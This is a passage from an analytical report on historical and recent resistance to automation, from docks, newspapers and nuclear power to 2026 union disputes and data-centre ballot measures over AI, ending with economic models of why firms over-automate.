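London's newspaper printers controlled their trade even more tightly. Their compositors set type on Linotype machines, which cast each line in hot metal. Computerised typesetting threatened to make the craft unnecessary, because journalists and clerks could type text straight into the system.

According to *Stop Press* in the London Review of Books, the craft unions decided who could enter the trade, and newspapers faced no foreign competition that might have forced them to cut costs. Newspapers also couldn't stockpile their product to sell during a strike, as a car maker can, because nobody buys yesterday's paper at full price. Union officials in each print shop knew that an owner could lose a whole edition to a single night's stoppage.

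In 1978 the owners of The Times and The Sunday Times tried to break the compositors' hold on typesetting. They had bought computerised equipment and said it would pay for itself only if half the composing-room jobs were cut. The leader of the compositors' union, the National Graphical Association (NGA), told The Spectator (1978) that he did not oppose the technology in principle but insisted that only his members should operate it. Management suspended publication on 30 November. A minister told Parliament that the NGA would join further talks only if management withdrew certain proposals (Hansard, 1978).

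The papers stayed shut for almost a year, which cost the owners an estimated £30 million or more, according to Macau Daily Times' *1979 Times returns after year-long dispute*. In July the owners agreed to resume publication without first settling the typesetting question with the NGA, according to NZPA-Reuter's *‘Times’ parley resumes after Thomson steps in*. The final terms gave management new disputes procedures and a phased staff cut of 16 to 18 per cent, rather than the 20 per cent it had wanted. The Spectator (1979) calculated that departing workers would receive nearly £20,000 on average, and some printers £40,000. The owners had shut the papers to put pressure on the printers, but they had no other workforce ready to produce them.

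Rupert Murdoch, who bought the titles in 1981, avoided that mistake. His company, News International, secretly equipped a printing plant at Wapping, two miles from Fleet Street, while negotiating with the unions over a new evening paper that it probably never meant to publish. When about 5,500 workers went on strike on 24 January 1986, Murdoch dismissed them and kept publishing the papers.

History & Policy's *Going to the Press* (2011), the record of a seminar with former union leaders and journalists, describes how Rupert Murdoch printed his newspapers at Wapping in 1986 without the print unions. Members of the electricians' union, the EETPU, helped to run the presses. TNT, a non-union haulage company, distributed the papers by road so that the rail unions could not stop them. The company offered journalists £2,000 and private health insurance if they crossed the picket line, and threatened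 to dismiss them if they did not. Most crossed. Lawyers had planned each step to stay within the new union laws.

The unions' old quarrels made this easier. Print unions had poached members from the electricians' union, and printers had undermined a journalists' strike at The Sun by continuing to print the paper. Brenda Dean, who led the largest print union during the dispute, also blamed local union officials who had blocked an earlier plan to reform casual work because they thought they could always stop the presses. The electricians' union didn't gain much from Wapping either, since Murdoch never gave it a recognition agreement.

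The strike lasted 54 weeks and ended in defeat for the strikers on 5 February 1987. According to the TUC, Britain's trade union federation, police made 1,262 arrests, and 670 printers at Wapping did work that had employed 6,800 people in Fleet Street. The Christian Science Monitor reported at the time that people credited Margaret Thatcher's union laws with enabling Rupert Murdoch to hold out against the strike.

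Several people at the seminar denied that the unions had opposed new technology. They had an interest in saying so, but the record from 1978 partly supports them. The National Graphical Association was willing to accept the new machines as long as its members ran them. However, the savings came mostly from needing fewer compositors, so this condition would have removed much of the reason to buy the machines.

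New York's compositors did better by settling earlier. In July 1974 their union let The New York Times, the Daily News and other papers automate typesetting in exchange for job security for 1,785 people, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. The Times printed its last Linotype issue four years later. Other American owners had already automated without a deal. In one case described in the London Review of Books, managers installed new equipment in a neighbouring building and taught non-union staff to use it. When the printers walked out over the change, production continued without a break and the company took the old machines to the dump.

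### Nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Dockworkers and printers could withhold their labour, but opponents of nuclear power mostly didn't work in the industry, so they had to persuade courts, regulators, politicians or voters to stop it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how societies respond to powerful technologies, uses the term "resisted technological temptation" for cases where somebody could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall mainly on others.

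AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) compares nuclear power in four countries, including France and Italy. France turned to nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis and now gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from it. The government announced its plan without a public or parliamentary debate, and large protests failed to stop it. In Italy, between 70 and 80 per cent of voters took the anti-nuclear side on each of three referendum questions in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country had closed all its plants by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94 per cent of voters rejected them in 2011, shortly after the Fukushima accident.

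Germany's anti-nuclear movement began with local opposition to a plant at Wyhl and gave rise to national organisations, including the Green Party. Germany has not started building a nuclear plant since 1982. A coalition that included the Greens decided to phase out the existing plants. Angela Merkel's government reversed that decision, then ordered its own phase-out after the Fukushima accident. The last reactors closed in April 2023.

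Opponents of nuclear power in the United States won some early local victories, such as the cancellation of a plant at Bodega Bay in California. They never defeated it nationally, but reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build and cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. AI Impacts attributes this to safety regulations that kept getting stricter, sometimes while a plant was under construction. It does not know whether activists intended this result or whether regulators had no reason to keep costs down.

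Cost, safety fears and organised opposition are hard to separate in the case of American nuclear power because each contributed to the others. Fear led to rules, rules raised costs, and high costs gave utilities a reason to stop ordering plants even when nobody was protesting. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* notes that a technology normally gets cheaper as people build more of it and learn how to do it better. By stopping construction, opponents also prevented most of this learning, so nuclear power stayed expensive. This helps explain how the movement could achieve lasting restraint without ever winning a national vote.

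Germany and Italy are better evidence that fear and organisation can prevail on their own, because those governments closed nuclear plants that were already running. Most of the cost of nuclear power is construction, so a finished plant is usually cheap to run. Germany evidently did not close its plants to save money. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of them added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs and caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, while avoiding only about $0.2 billion a year in accident risk and waste.

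AI Impacts' main doubt about its own examples is whether anyone had a strong incentive to use the technologies. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which a utility can't sell. A society may find it easier to give up a technology when the gains are spread over millions of people than when they go to one company. AI Impacts expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily, which would make AI harder to restrain.

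Recent demand for nuclear power somewhat supports this explanation. Technology companies now have a strong private interest in new reactors because they want electricity for AI. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) describes efforts to fast-track nuclear plants to power AI, and warns that these efforts raise serious safety and oversight concerns.

Since the late 1990s the European Union has allowed farmers to grow almost no genetically modified crops, while farmers in the United States, Brazil and Argentina have planted them on a large scale. European farmers still feed their animals imported modified soya, so the crops remain part of Europe's food supply. The restriction also didn't stop companies from developing the crops elsewhere.

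Europe restricted genetically modified crops without proof that they were dangerous. *Genetically Modified Organisms*, a paper that treats the crops as a lesson for AI governance, notes that most scientists and policy elites consider them safe. It is hard to tell how much of the restriction is due to public fear, to campaigners, or to European farmers having less to gain from the crops. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists the crops only as a plausible case that it has not investigated.

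### Scientists and ethics boards

Professions can restrain a technology by deciding what counts as acceptable work. In 1974, scientists proposed cooling the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that such geoengineering could be worth trillions of dollars a year, but climate scientists treated research on it as taboo for three decades. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Campaigners and many scientists still oppose even small outdoor experiments, partly because nobody has shown that the method is safe, although that is difficult to show without experiments.

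The taboo lasted a long time but collapsed quickly because it depended on a small community in which one prominent person could change what others felt free to study. Medical ethics boards can restrain research more effectively because researchers need their permission. They have long been reluctant to approve challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. During the covid pandemic, the first such trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested by slower methods.

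AI Impacts thinks the boards are so cautious because people blame them for approving a trial that goes wrong but rarely for rejecting one they should have approved. This gives them a steady reason to say no, even when nobody organises a protest. It is less clear that they were holding back a determined industry, because vaccine makers might not have earned much more by finishing a couple of months earlier, even if doing so would have saved many patients.

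### The conditions for lasting restraint

The dock and newspaper disputes suggest that workers can hold a technology back only if they control a place or task that the employer needs and cannot bypass. Governments can restrict a technology directly, but only within their borders.

| Case | What the resisters controlled | Way round it | Role of the state | How long the restraint held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
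| West Coast docks | Cargo handling along the coast | Few other ports | Not decisive in the 1960 bargain | Until the union sold it in 1960 |
| East Coast docks | Cargo handling from Maine to Texas | Few, since the contract covers new terminals | Biden declined to intervene | Ban on full automation runs to 2030 |
| Fleet Street | Typesetting and entry to the trade | A new plant with other workers | Hostile by 1986 | Until 1986 |
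| German nuclear power | Votes and a place in government | Coal and other sources of electricity | Ordered the closures | No new plants begun after 1982 |
| GM crops in the EU | Permission to plant | Imports | Imposed the restriction | Since the late 1990s |

The state matters most when the two sides are otherwise evenly matched. Biden's refusal to intervene let the dockworkers use leverage they already had. At Wapping, the law and the police helped Murdoch, but they would have helped him much less without a working plant. The printers had been strong in 1978 because the owner had nowhere else to print. An owner with money and a plan could change that by secretly building a new plant, but port employers can't build a second New York harbour that way.

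Unlike the other conditions, compensation rarely keeps a machine out. The ILWU and the New York compositors accepted it in return for letting the machines in. It can still be a good bargain, especially for workers who expect resistance to fail eventually, but it mostly protects those who already have the job. Later workers get little unless the union secures something like the container royalty, which continues as long as cargo keeps arriving.

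These cases can't show how often resistance works. AI Impacts deliberately looks for technologies that societies held back, and dock and newspaper disputes are famous partly because the unions were unusually strong. Those unions could stop a port or a newspaper, which most office workers have never been able to do.

American railway firemen do not fit the pattern well. Their job was to keep up the fire on steam locomotives, which diesels did not have. In 1937, when steam still pulled most trains, the railways agreed to keep firemen on most diesels. Diesels replaced steam over the next two decades, and the firemen stayed on, officially as lookouts and assistants to the driver. The railways could not move their tracks, but they were losing business to lorries, so competition should have threatened the arrangement long before it ended. It lasted until 1963, when Congress sent the dispute to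 compulsory arbitration, and the arbitrators allowed the railways to phase out about 90 per cent of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service. The two sides did not reach a final settlement until 1972.

The firemen agreed to the diesel without delaying it, and kept their jobs for another quarter of a century even though it made most of their work unnecessary. One reason is that the agreement covered railways across the country, so no railway could undercut another by dropping its firemen. It probably also helped that the union made its bargain while its members could still stop most of the country's trains, just as the ILWU made its own before containers took over the docks. The London compositors still had that kind of power when The Times closed in 1978 and used it to keep control of typesetting, but Murdoch no longer needed them by the time they walked out in 1986.

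## What has resistance to AI achieved since 2023?

People who have resisted AI since 2023 have mostly won conditions on how employers use it. Some have won money, and voters in dozens of American towns have blocked or restricted data centres, which house the computers AI runs on. None of this has stopped employers in general from adopting AI, although many of the unions involved never asked them to stop.

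Campaigns against AI have had five types of result. Some have halted a system or a building altogether, while others have only delayed one. Some have won conditions on how a project goes ahead, and some have won compensation for the people it harms. Others have had no effect.

### What people object to

Some people oppose automating a job because they think AI would do it badly. Others think a person should do the job no matter how good AI becomes. The difference matters for the resilience argument because opposition based on poor performance should fade as AI improves.

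Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard tried to separate these objections in *Performance or Principle* (2025). They asked a sample of Americans, matched to the census, about 940 occupations and collected 23,570 ratings, according to the abstract quoted in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). Respondents supported automating 30 per cent of the occupations with the AI of the time, and 58 per cent when the researchers described an AI that outperformed people and cost less. They still opposed automating only 12 per cent on moral grounds, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership.

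The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* stresses that better and cheaper AI won't automatically lead to widespread automation. That is true of the protected 12 per cent, but elsewhere much of the opposition disappeared once the imagined machine was good enough. Riley advises companies to find out where the public most values a "personal touch" before they automate, according to *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs*.

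The survey has two weaknesses as a forecast of resistance. It collected only about 25 ratings per occupation, so the overall shares are more reliable than the result for any one occupation. Respondents were also mostly judging other people's work, and someone happy to see bookkeeping automated might feel differently if she were a bookkeeper.

The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, asked 1,200 workers about AI. Of these, 95 per cent wanted people to decide on hiring, firing and pay, and 94 per cent wanted to know whether their employer was using AI to monitor them, according to Hsu (2026), in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*. The federation campaigns for laws on both points, so it had an interest in the answers, but the wording of the questions alone is unlikely to explain such large majorities. In exit polls for the November 2026 US elections,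 most voters thought AI did more harm than good, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

Meanwhile, people keep using AI. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, claimed 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. The accounting firm EY found that summer that nearly seven in ten American state and local agencies had adopted generative AI tools or were introducing them, according to the Greek business site Newmoney. Heavy use doesn't prove approval, since an employer may require it and even someone objecting to a nearby data centre may use ChatGPT to draft the objection. But boycotting a product is one of the few kinds of leverage that almost everyone has, and there is little sign of a large-scale boycott of AI.

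### Hollywood in 2023

Hollywood's writers went on strike in May 2023, and its actors joined them in July. The writers' strike lasted 148 days and the actors' lasted 118. AI was one of several issues, along with pay from streaming.

The writers' contract allowed studios to use AI but stopped them from treating AI-generated text as a writer's work or as source material, so a studio could not use an AI draft to reduce a writer's fee or credit. Studios also could not require writers to use AI, and they had to tell writers when material they gave them was AI-generated. The two sides left open whether studios could train AI on existing scripts. The actors' contract required studios to get a performer's consent and pay them when making a digital replica of them.

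These terms were mostly conditions, with some compensation for actors. The strikers had leverage because studios could not make new programmes without them. But the contracts could not protect them from competitors outside the agreement, such as foreign studios or amateurs who make videos with AI at home.

### Hyundai's robots

Hyundai Motor's Korean workers face competition from the company's factory in the US state of Georgia, where Hyundai plans to use Atlas, a humanoid robot, from 2028. Hyundai took full ownership of Boston Dynamics, which makes Atlas, in July 2026, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Atlas can lift up to 50 kilograms and change its battery in under three minutes. It is still worse than people at work that depends on touch, such as laying cables, attaching delicate trim and fitting rubber seals.

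Hyundai Motor's Korean union demanded a say over every robot the company introduced. In June, it was preparing to threaten a strike to win job protection, according to *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026). In the strike vote, 92 per cent of members backed action.

Strikes followed in July and August, totalling 60 hours, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). On 21 August the union began its first full-scale strike in ten years, and about 40,000 workers stopped work at three plants. The two sides reached a tentative agreement four days later. Members approved it with 61.5 per cent in favour, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor union approves wage deal*.

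The workers did well on pay. Hyundai raised monthly base pay by 100,000 won ($73) and added a bonus of four months' base pay plus 12.7 million won and 15 company shares. The union valued the package at 40.84 million won (about $30,000) per member. Hyundai also agreed to withdraw its damages claims against the union and to extend the retirement age if the law changes.

The union won much less on robots. Hyundai will share information on new projects. *Hyundai Motor’s South Korean union approves wage deal* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company will also hold further talks about employment when it introduces new businesses. Hyundai will hire 500 technical workers by 2028, a commitment that Lee's *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026) links to fears about automation. Those hires equal about 1.3 per cent of the union's membership, so the workforce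 could still shrink if more people than that retire. None of the reported terms gives the union a veto over robots. After the vote, Hyundai announced that both sides recognised AI and robotics as "essential to the future of mobility".

The settlement is therefore mostly compensation, with a weak condition attached. The union still had leverage. Industry estimates put lost sales at 2.3 trillion won and lost production at 55,200 vehicles, while Hyundai's own figure was more than 1 trillion won. On either estimate, the company still badly needed its Korean workers. It agreed to a package that the union valued at about 1.6 trillion won across the membership, evidently because it was more willing to concede money than control over its robots.

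A veto in Korea could have kept Atlas out of the plants where the union's members work, but Hyundai could still have installed the robot in Georgia, found its faults and improved it there. If the robots proved cheap and reliable, Hyundai could build its next models in Georgia instead of Korea, and a strict veto might even encourage it to do so. The East Coast dockworkers avoided this problem because their contract covered the rival ports and any new terminals.

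That outside option will take time to develop, because Hyundai can't quickly replace its Korean output and the robots are not due to start work until 2028. Until then, the union can bargain from roughly the position it held in August. It may do best to use that time to seek guarantees about where Hyundai will build particular models, since a ban on robots would do little to protect jobs at a plant if Hyundai moved its production elsewhere.

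### Oakland and San José

City workers have an advantage over car workers because a city can't move its street repairs to Georgia. In October 2026, more than 94 per cent of the members of IFPTE Local 21 in Oakland, California, voted to authorise a strike (Russell, 2026, *Major Oakland union votes to authorize strike amid contentious contract talks*). The union, which represents one of the largest groups of city employees, wanted a guarantee that nobody would lose a job or face discipline because of AI. It also wanted notice before the city introduced new technology, information on how it worked, and the right to bargain over its use.

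The city settled within about a week, and the union called off the strike it had planned for 5 November. According to Newmoney, the three-year deal requires the city to retrain or reassign workers whose jobs are at risk from automation instead of dismissing them.

It is hard to tell how much AI contributed to the strike vote. *In the Details, Week Ending Wrap Up, 11/1/2026* (Yassin, 2026) describes the dispute as one over pay, pensions and health costs and does not mention AI. According to Yassin's sources, the city first offered no cost-of-living rise and wanted workers to pay more towards their benefits. It later agreed to rises of 2.5, 2.5 and 4 per cent and dropped the demand on benefits. SEIU 1021, another large city union, won a similar deal after a 95 per cent strike vote. Its public account of the dispute, *City of Oakland*, doesn't mention AI either.

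Oakland's workers most likely won the AI clause because it was part of a pay dispute. Members were already willing to strike over money, and a promise to retrain people probably cost the city much less than the pay rises did. The clause also wasn't a large step from SEIU's previous contract, which had strengthened workers' right to redeployment and barred the city from replacing laid-off staff with contractors.

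The retraining clause is a condition that protects current workers, as the West Coast dockworkers' agreement did in 1960, but apparently not their jobs. When a retrained clerk retires, the city may be free to use the software for her old work.

San José reached a similar tentative agreement with two unions that represent more than half of its nearly 8,000 workers. According to the Chinese-language World Journal's *聖荷西市公務員工會 暫緩罷工危機*, the deal bars the city from hiring, firing, promoting or disciplining anyone based on AI software alone. Members had authorised a strike in August. They feared that the city would automate some of their work to save money, which a rule on personnel decisions does little to prevent.

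### Hospitals and public transport

Nurses have objected to software that calculates how many hours of care a patient needs, which affects staffing, and to systems that automate the handover between shifts. They argue that the technology misses things an experienced nurse would notice. Hsu reports that their union, National Nurses United, has persuaded some hospitals to negotiate over these systems but has not been able to stop hospitals from using them.

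In Ontario, the union OPSEU failed to win even advance notice of hospitals' "anticipated" use of AI. OPSEU represents more than 200,000 public workers, and the dispute, which covered 14,000 hospital employees, went to arbitration in August. Global News' *Ontario public-sector unions push province for workplace AI safeguards* reports that the arbitrators ruled that existing contract language was enough and that notice would be too "onerous". They reasoned that AI was now in so much high-tech equipment, often as another company's trade secret, that hospitals could hardly comply.

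That reasoning could weaken many agreements. A union can bargain much more easily over a new crane, which everyone can see arrive, than over software that a supplier adds to a hospital scanner in a routine update. If the hospital doesn't know which of its machines use AI, its staff are unlikely to notice the change before they depend on it.

Bus drivers in Columbus, Ohio, have one of the strongest protections against automation. In 2024 the Transport Workers Union won a veto over any plan by the Central Ohio Transit Authority to use autonomous vehicles in its services. Other unions now treat this as a model, according to Newmoney. The union's president, John Samuelsen, supports systems that prevent collisions or make buses and trains run more reliably, but thinks employers pay too little attention to safety when they automate.

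The drivers' veto could block driverless buses in Columbus for as long as it stays in the contract. But the contract is with the transit authority, so it doesn't bind private robotaxi companies. Drivers could still lose their jobs if passengers switched from buses to robotaxis.

Public-sector workers in Florida and New York are trying to keep the robotaxi company Waymo from operating there. They argue that driverless cars are unsafe and threaten jobs. Their campaign depends on politicians, because the workers have no contract with Waymo and cannot strike against it.

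### Laws on automated decisions

California has turned one of the unions' main demands into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the "No Robo Bosses" bill, which stops employers from dismissing or disciplining anyone solely on the decision of an automated system. He also signed a bill that limits AI monitoring of workers, including systems that try to detect their emotions. IFPTE and other unions had backed both bills.

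The word "solely" gives employers considerable leeway. A warehouse could let a program rank its staff and have a manager approve the bottom ten names each week. Workers keep some agency if the manager investigates each case and sometimes refuses, but the law achieves little if she approves every list in two minutes. The law also deals more with who makes the decision than with why, so a company could apparently still lay off a department to replace it with AI as long as a person decided to.

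A New York law that took effect in December 2025 protects workers in state agencies from replacement by AI, but it doesn't cover private-sector workers. Legislators may find it easier to promise this protection to state employees because state agencies don't have to compete with rival companies.

### Votes against data centres

Opponents of data centres have won some of the clearest halts. On 3 November 2026, alongside the congressional elections, voters in ten states voted on local measures to restrict them. According to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), voters approved 44 restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counted 41 measures, of which at least 33 had passed. The counts differ because trackers included different measures and some results came late. Both articles found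 only one industry victory, in Harwood, North Dakota, which has fewer than a thousand residents.

Voters in at least six places banned data centre construction outright. Others adopted temporary moratoriums, limits on energy use or a requirement for voters to approve new projects, and some only advised officials to act, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. One of the strictest measures, in Kansas, bans data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. The ban lasts ten years, and only another public vote can reverse it.

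Technology companies and their allies outspent the campaigners by about 100 to 1, according to an estimate from the campaign group Data Center Resistance in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The group has a reason to stress the imbalance, but the exact ratio hardly matters because about 77 per cent of voters chose restriction.

Most of these voters complained about electricity bills, water, noise and pollution, rather than trying to protect jobs from AI. In Joliet, Illinois, where nearly 80 per cent voted for restrictions, Black and Latino residents had been fighting pollution from warehouses and lorries for years. Still, attitudes to AI probably played some part. CBS News found that voters who thought AI would help society were more open to a local data centre than those who thought it did more harm than good.

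A town has strong leverage over what is built on its own land but none over what is built in the next town. In *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues), More Perfect Union, an outlet that favours the restrictions, counted 265,967 votes on the local measures, or only about 6,000 per measure. A company that loses in one small town can look for another, and people in the first town can still use AI that runs in the second. Several analysts expected projects to move to other states, and it is unclear how the votes will affect those already under way.

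Local opposition doesn't always stop a project. In June, Oracle and OpenAI broke ground on a 1.4-gigawatt data centre in Saline Township, Michigan, although many residents and local lawmakers opposed it. Governor Gretchen Whitmer attended the ceremony, as did the president of the national building trades unions, which backed the project, according to Truthout's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*.

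### Texas and the national elections

A state can do much more than a town to limit data centres. Texas has roughly a quarter of the American data-centre capacity due to open by 2030. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had encouraged companies to build there, but in 2026 he paused all new data-centre connections to the power grid while the state carried out an energy audit, according to Slade and colleagues.

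It isn't clear how much of this delay to credit to resistance. Data centres already used 8 per cent of the state's power, so Abbott had a practical reason to stop and check. He was also running for re-election against Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised an immediate statewide moratorium. Hinojosa won, and if she keeps her promise when she takes office in January 2027, the delay could last much longer.

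Candidates who opposed data centres won elsewhere too. Keisha Lance Bottoms became the first Democrat in more than two decades to win Georgia's governorship, partly on a promise of a moratorium. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat a sitting senator he had called "the face of data centers". More Perfect Union counted six winning candidates for governor and at least 47 for Congress who supported a moratorium.

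These victories can't all be counted as votes against AI. An NBC exit poll found that 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, but voters can call many issues major at once. A Marquette poll found strong opposition to data centres in Wisconsin, but voters there ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy among their concerns. Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, found in his own poll that 55 per cent of Ohio adults opposed data centres in their communities, but he told FOX 2 Detroit that it was difficult to establish a direct causal link to candidates' defeats.

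A national moratorium on data centres is still a long way off. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for one in March 2026. More Perfect Union counted 47 supporters, who would fill fewer than one in ten seats in Congress. Even if Congress passed the bill, President Donald Trump could veto it, and he has warned that communities that reject data centres will end up "backwards and poor".

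Unions disagree about it too. Those representing nurses, flight attendants and university professors back the bill. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers has asked its 900,000 members to oppose any moratorium, because data centres give them work. Critics call these jobs temporary, but Don Slaiman, a political coordinator for the union, told Hsu that it had contracts extending years ahead and that members would keep upgrading the equipment. Some electricians may therefore be earning good money from data centres that will help to automate nurses' paperwork. The AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, wants rules for AI but opposes a moratorium.

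The elections put pressure on the companies. Investors sold AI shares heavily afterwards. On 5 November OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of the electricity and infrastructure its data centres need and to introduce new plans to protect the environment. If OpenAI keeps this promise, residents will have won a form of compensation. Keeping the promise would also remove one of the main reasons people gave for voting no, which might make the next data centre easier to build.

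### Halts, delays and conditions

Halts have been local, and the other side usually has a way round them.

| Case | Result | Type | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollywood, 2023 | Limits on AI scripts; consent and pay for digital replicas | Condition and compensation | AI productions outside the contracts |
| Hyundai, 2026 | Higher pay, 500 hires, information and talks | Compensation and a weak condition | Robots in Georgia |
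| Oakland, 2026 | Retraining or reassignment instead of dismissal | Condition | Leaving posts empty when people retire |
| San José, 2026 | No personnel decisions by AI alone | Condition | Automating the work itself |
| American nurses | Talks at some hospitals | Condition at most | Continued use of the software |
| Ontario hospitals | Arbitrators refused advance notice | No effect | New AI without notice |
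| Columbus buses, 2024 | Union veto over autonomous vehicles | Halt, if the union uses it | Private robotaxis |
| California's "No Robo Bosses" law | No dismissal or discipline by AI alone | Condition | Layoffs that a manager approves |
| Local data-centre votes, 2026 | Bans, moratoriums and other limits | Halt, delay or condition | Building elsewhere |
| Texas grid, 2026 | Pause during an audit | Delay | Connection after the audit |
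| Saline Township, 2026 | Construction began | No effect | The data centre itself |

The large number of conditions partly reflects what unions wanted. *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2025) describes a fairly consistent position among American unions: AI could raise productivity and benefit society, but workers should help decide where and how employers use it. Shuler describes her movement as "anti-greed" rather than anti-technology. It would be unfair to count the lack of a ban as a defeat for a union that never sought one. But unions choose demands they think they can win, so their moderation may partly reflect weakness.

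As with the historical cases, the table mostly leaves out failures and successes that drew little attention, so it can't show how often resistance works. For example, an office that introduces a chatbot and leaves three vacancies unfilled rarely makes the news.

All of these gains are recent, and their value depends on how well people can enforce them. Oakland's clause will matter only when the city tries to automate a job. A union will then have to show that AI, rather than a budget cut, put the job at risk, and the city will have a reason to blame the budget.

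## Why is it hard to coordinate even when most people would gain?

The Columbus bus drivers can keep driverless buses off their own routes, but they can't stop a robotaxi company from taking their passengers. An employer that agrees to limit automation similarly worries about losing customers to rivals that haven't. Firms may automate even when all of them would do better with less automation, because any firm that held back alone would be at a disadvantage.

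The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account of the collective action problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that people in a large group will leave the work to one another unless the group can force them to contribute, or offers something that only contributors receive, such as a union's legal help. Small groups do better because each member gets a larger share of the benefit and the others notice who doesn't contribute.

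The larger side in a dispute can lose even if it has more at stake. Suppose a change in the law would cost a million clerks $1,000 each and earn one software company $10 million. Together the clerks would lose a hundred times as much as the company would gain, but the company will pay for a lobbyist, while most of the clerks won't write a letter.

### Ten firms and their customers

Suppose ten firms sell to the same town, and each could save £10 million by replacing its staff with machines. When one firm does this, the people it lays off spend less in the town, and each of the ten firms loses £2 million. A firm that automates alone therefore ends up £8 million better off.

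| Other firms that automate | Result for a firm that keeps its staff | Result for a firm that automates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +8 |
| Five | −10 | −2 |
| All nine | −18 | −10 |

Each of the ten firms does better by 8 if it automates, whatever the others do, so all ten automate. Together they save 100 but lose 200, which leaves each firm 10 worse off than if none had automated.

Every manager can work out the bottom row of the table, but foresight doesn't help, because a manager who keeps her staff while the other nine firms automate loses 18 instead of 10. Promises don't help much either, because each firm does best by breaking its promise while the others keep theirs. A single owner of all ten firms would keep the staff, because automating any one firm would save her 10 but cost her 20.

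In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) build a fuller model of the same mechanism. Identical firms compete in one industry and make a single, simultaneous decision about what share of their tasks to hand to AI. AI is cheaper than a worker, but each further task is harder to automate than the last. Workers spend part of their wages on the industry's products, while in the basic version the owners spend nothing on them. Wages stay fixed, and everyone knows exactly how layoffs will affect sales.

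In this model, each automated task costs the industry λ(1 − η)w in sales, where w is the wage, η is the share of lost income that laid-off workers recover, and λ is the share of income they spend on the industry's products. In an industry of N firms, the firm that automates bears only 1/N of that loss but keeps the whole saving, so it automates more than would be best even for the owners as a group. Firms in a highly competitive market automate twice as much as they would if they could act together when AI costs 30 per cent of a wage, laid-off workers recover 30 per cent of their lost income, and they spend half their income on the industry's products.

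Contrary to common intuition, more competition and more productive AI both make the problem worse in the model. More competition means that each firm bears a smaller share of the damage. When AI becomes more productive, each firm hopes to use the extra output to take customers from its rivals, but they all do the same and the gains cancel out.

### Which remedies would work

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six remedies and conclude, in the version of their paper published in March 2026, that only a tax on automation fully corrects the problem. In the example of the ten firms, a universal basic income adds the same amount to every firm's sales whether or not it automates, so the advantage of 8 from automating remains. A 50 per cent tax on profits halves that advantage to 4, so each firm still gains by automating.

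Retraining helps because workers who find new jobs keep spending, but in the model some excess automation remains unless they recover all their lost income. Giving workers a share of profits helps a little for the same reason, but no firm would do it voluntarily because it would pay the full cost while most of the extra spending went to its rivals. Bargaining between a firm and its own staff can make layoffs more expensive, but it leaves out the other firms that lose customers. An agreement among the firms fails because each gains by breaking it and, in the model, can't see how much the others have automated.

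The tax charges each firm for the losses it causes the others. In the ten-firm example the tax is 18, although anything above 8 would stop a firm from automating. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, which would reduce the damage from later layoffs and therefore the tax. Measuring automation would be difficult, but a tax office can demand payroll and purchasing records that a competitor cannot. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also warn that a country acting alone might push automation abroad.

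How much this matters depends on how much spending disappears. In the ten-firm example, if each automation cost the town's firms less than 10 in total instead of 20, every firm would gain from automating and there would be no trap. *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, a blog post about a similar prediction of spiralling layoffs, makes the standard objection that cheaper production lowers prices, which leads people to buy more and slows the spiral. The layoff model includes falling prices, but they don't restore the firms' lost revenue, because total spending depends on what workers earn. Lower prices do help shoppers, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that their measure of welfare understates that benefit.

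*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) uses a broader model, in which consumption falls if few people own the machines, low-skilled workers are heavily exposed, and automation makes it harder for them to move up. Consumption rises if ownership is broad and the productivity gain is large. A rough check against American data puts the United States near the boundary between the two cases. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe their own result as a vulnerability in the economy, not a diagnosis of a crisis, because layoffs have not yet reached the scale that would reveal it.

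### When firms follow one another

Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, are more hopeful about firms' ability to coordinate. A law office can rent AI by the request and stop paying when work dries up, but it has to pay a team of lawyers even in quiet months. They assume that in some services a human team using AI earns more from each additional client than AI alone does, because clients value checking, accountability and work made to order. Keeping the team is therefore more profitable than automating when local demand is high, but less profitable when it is low.

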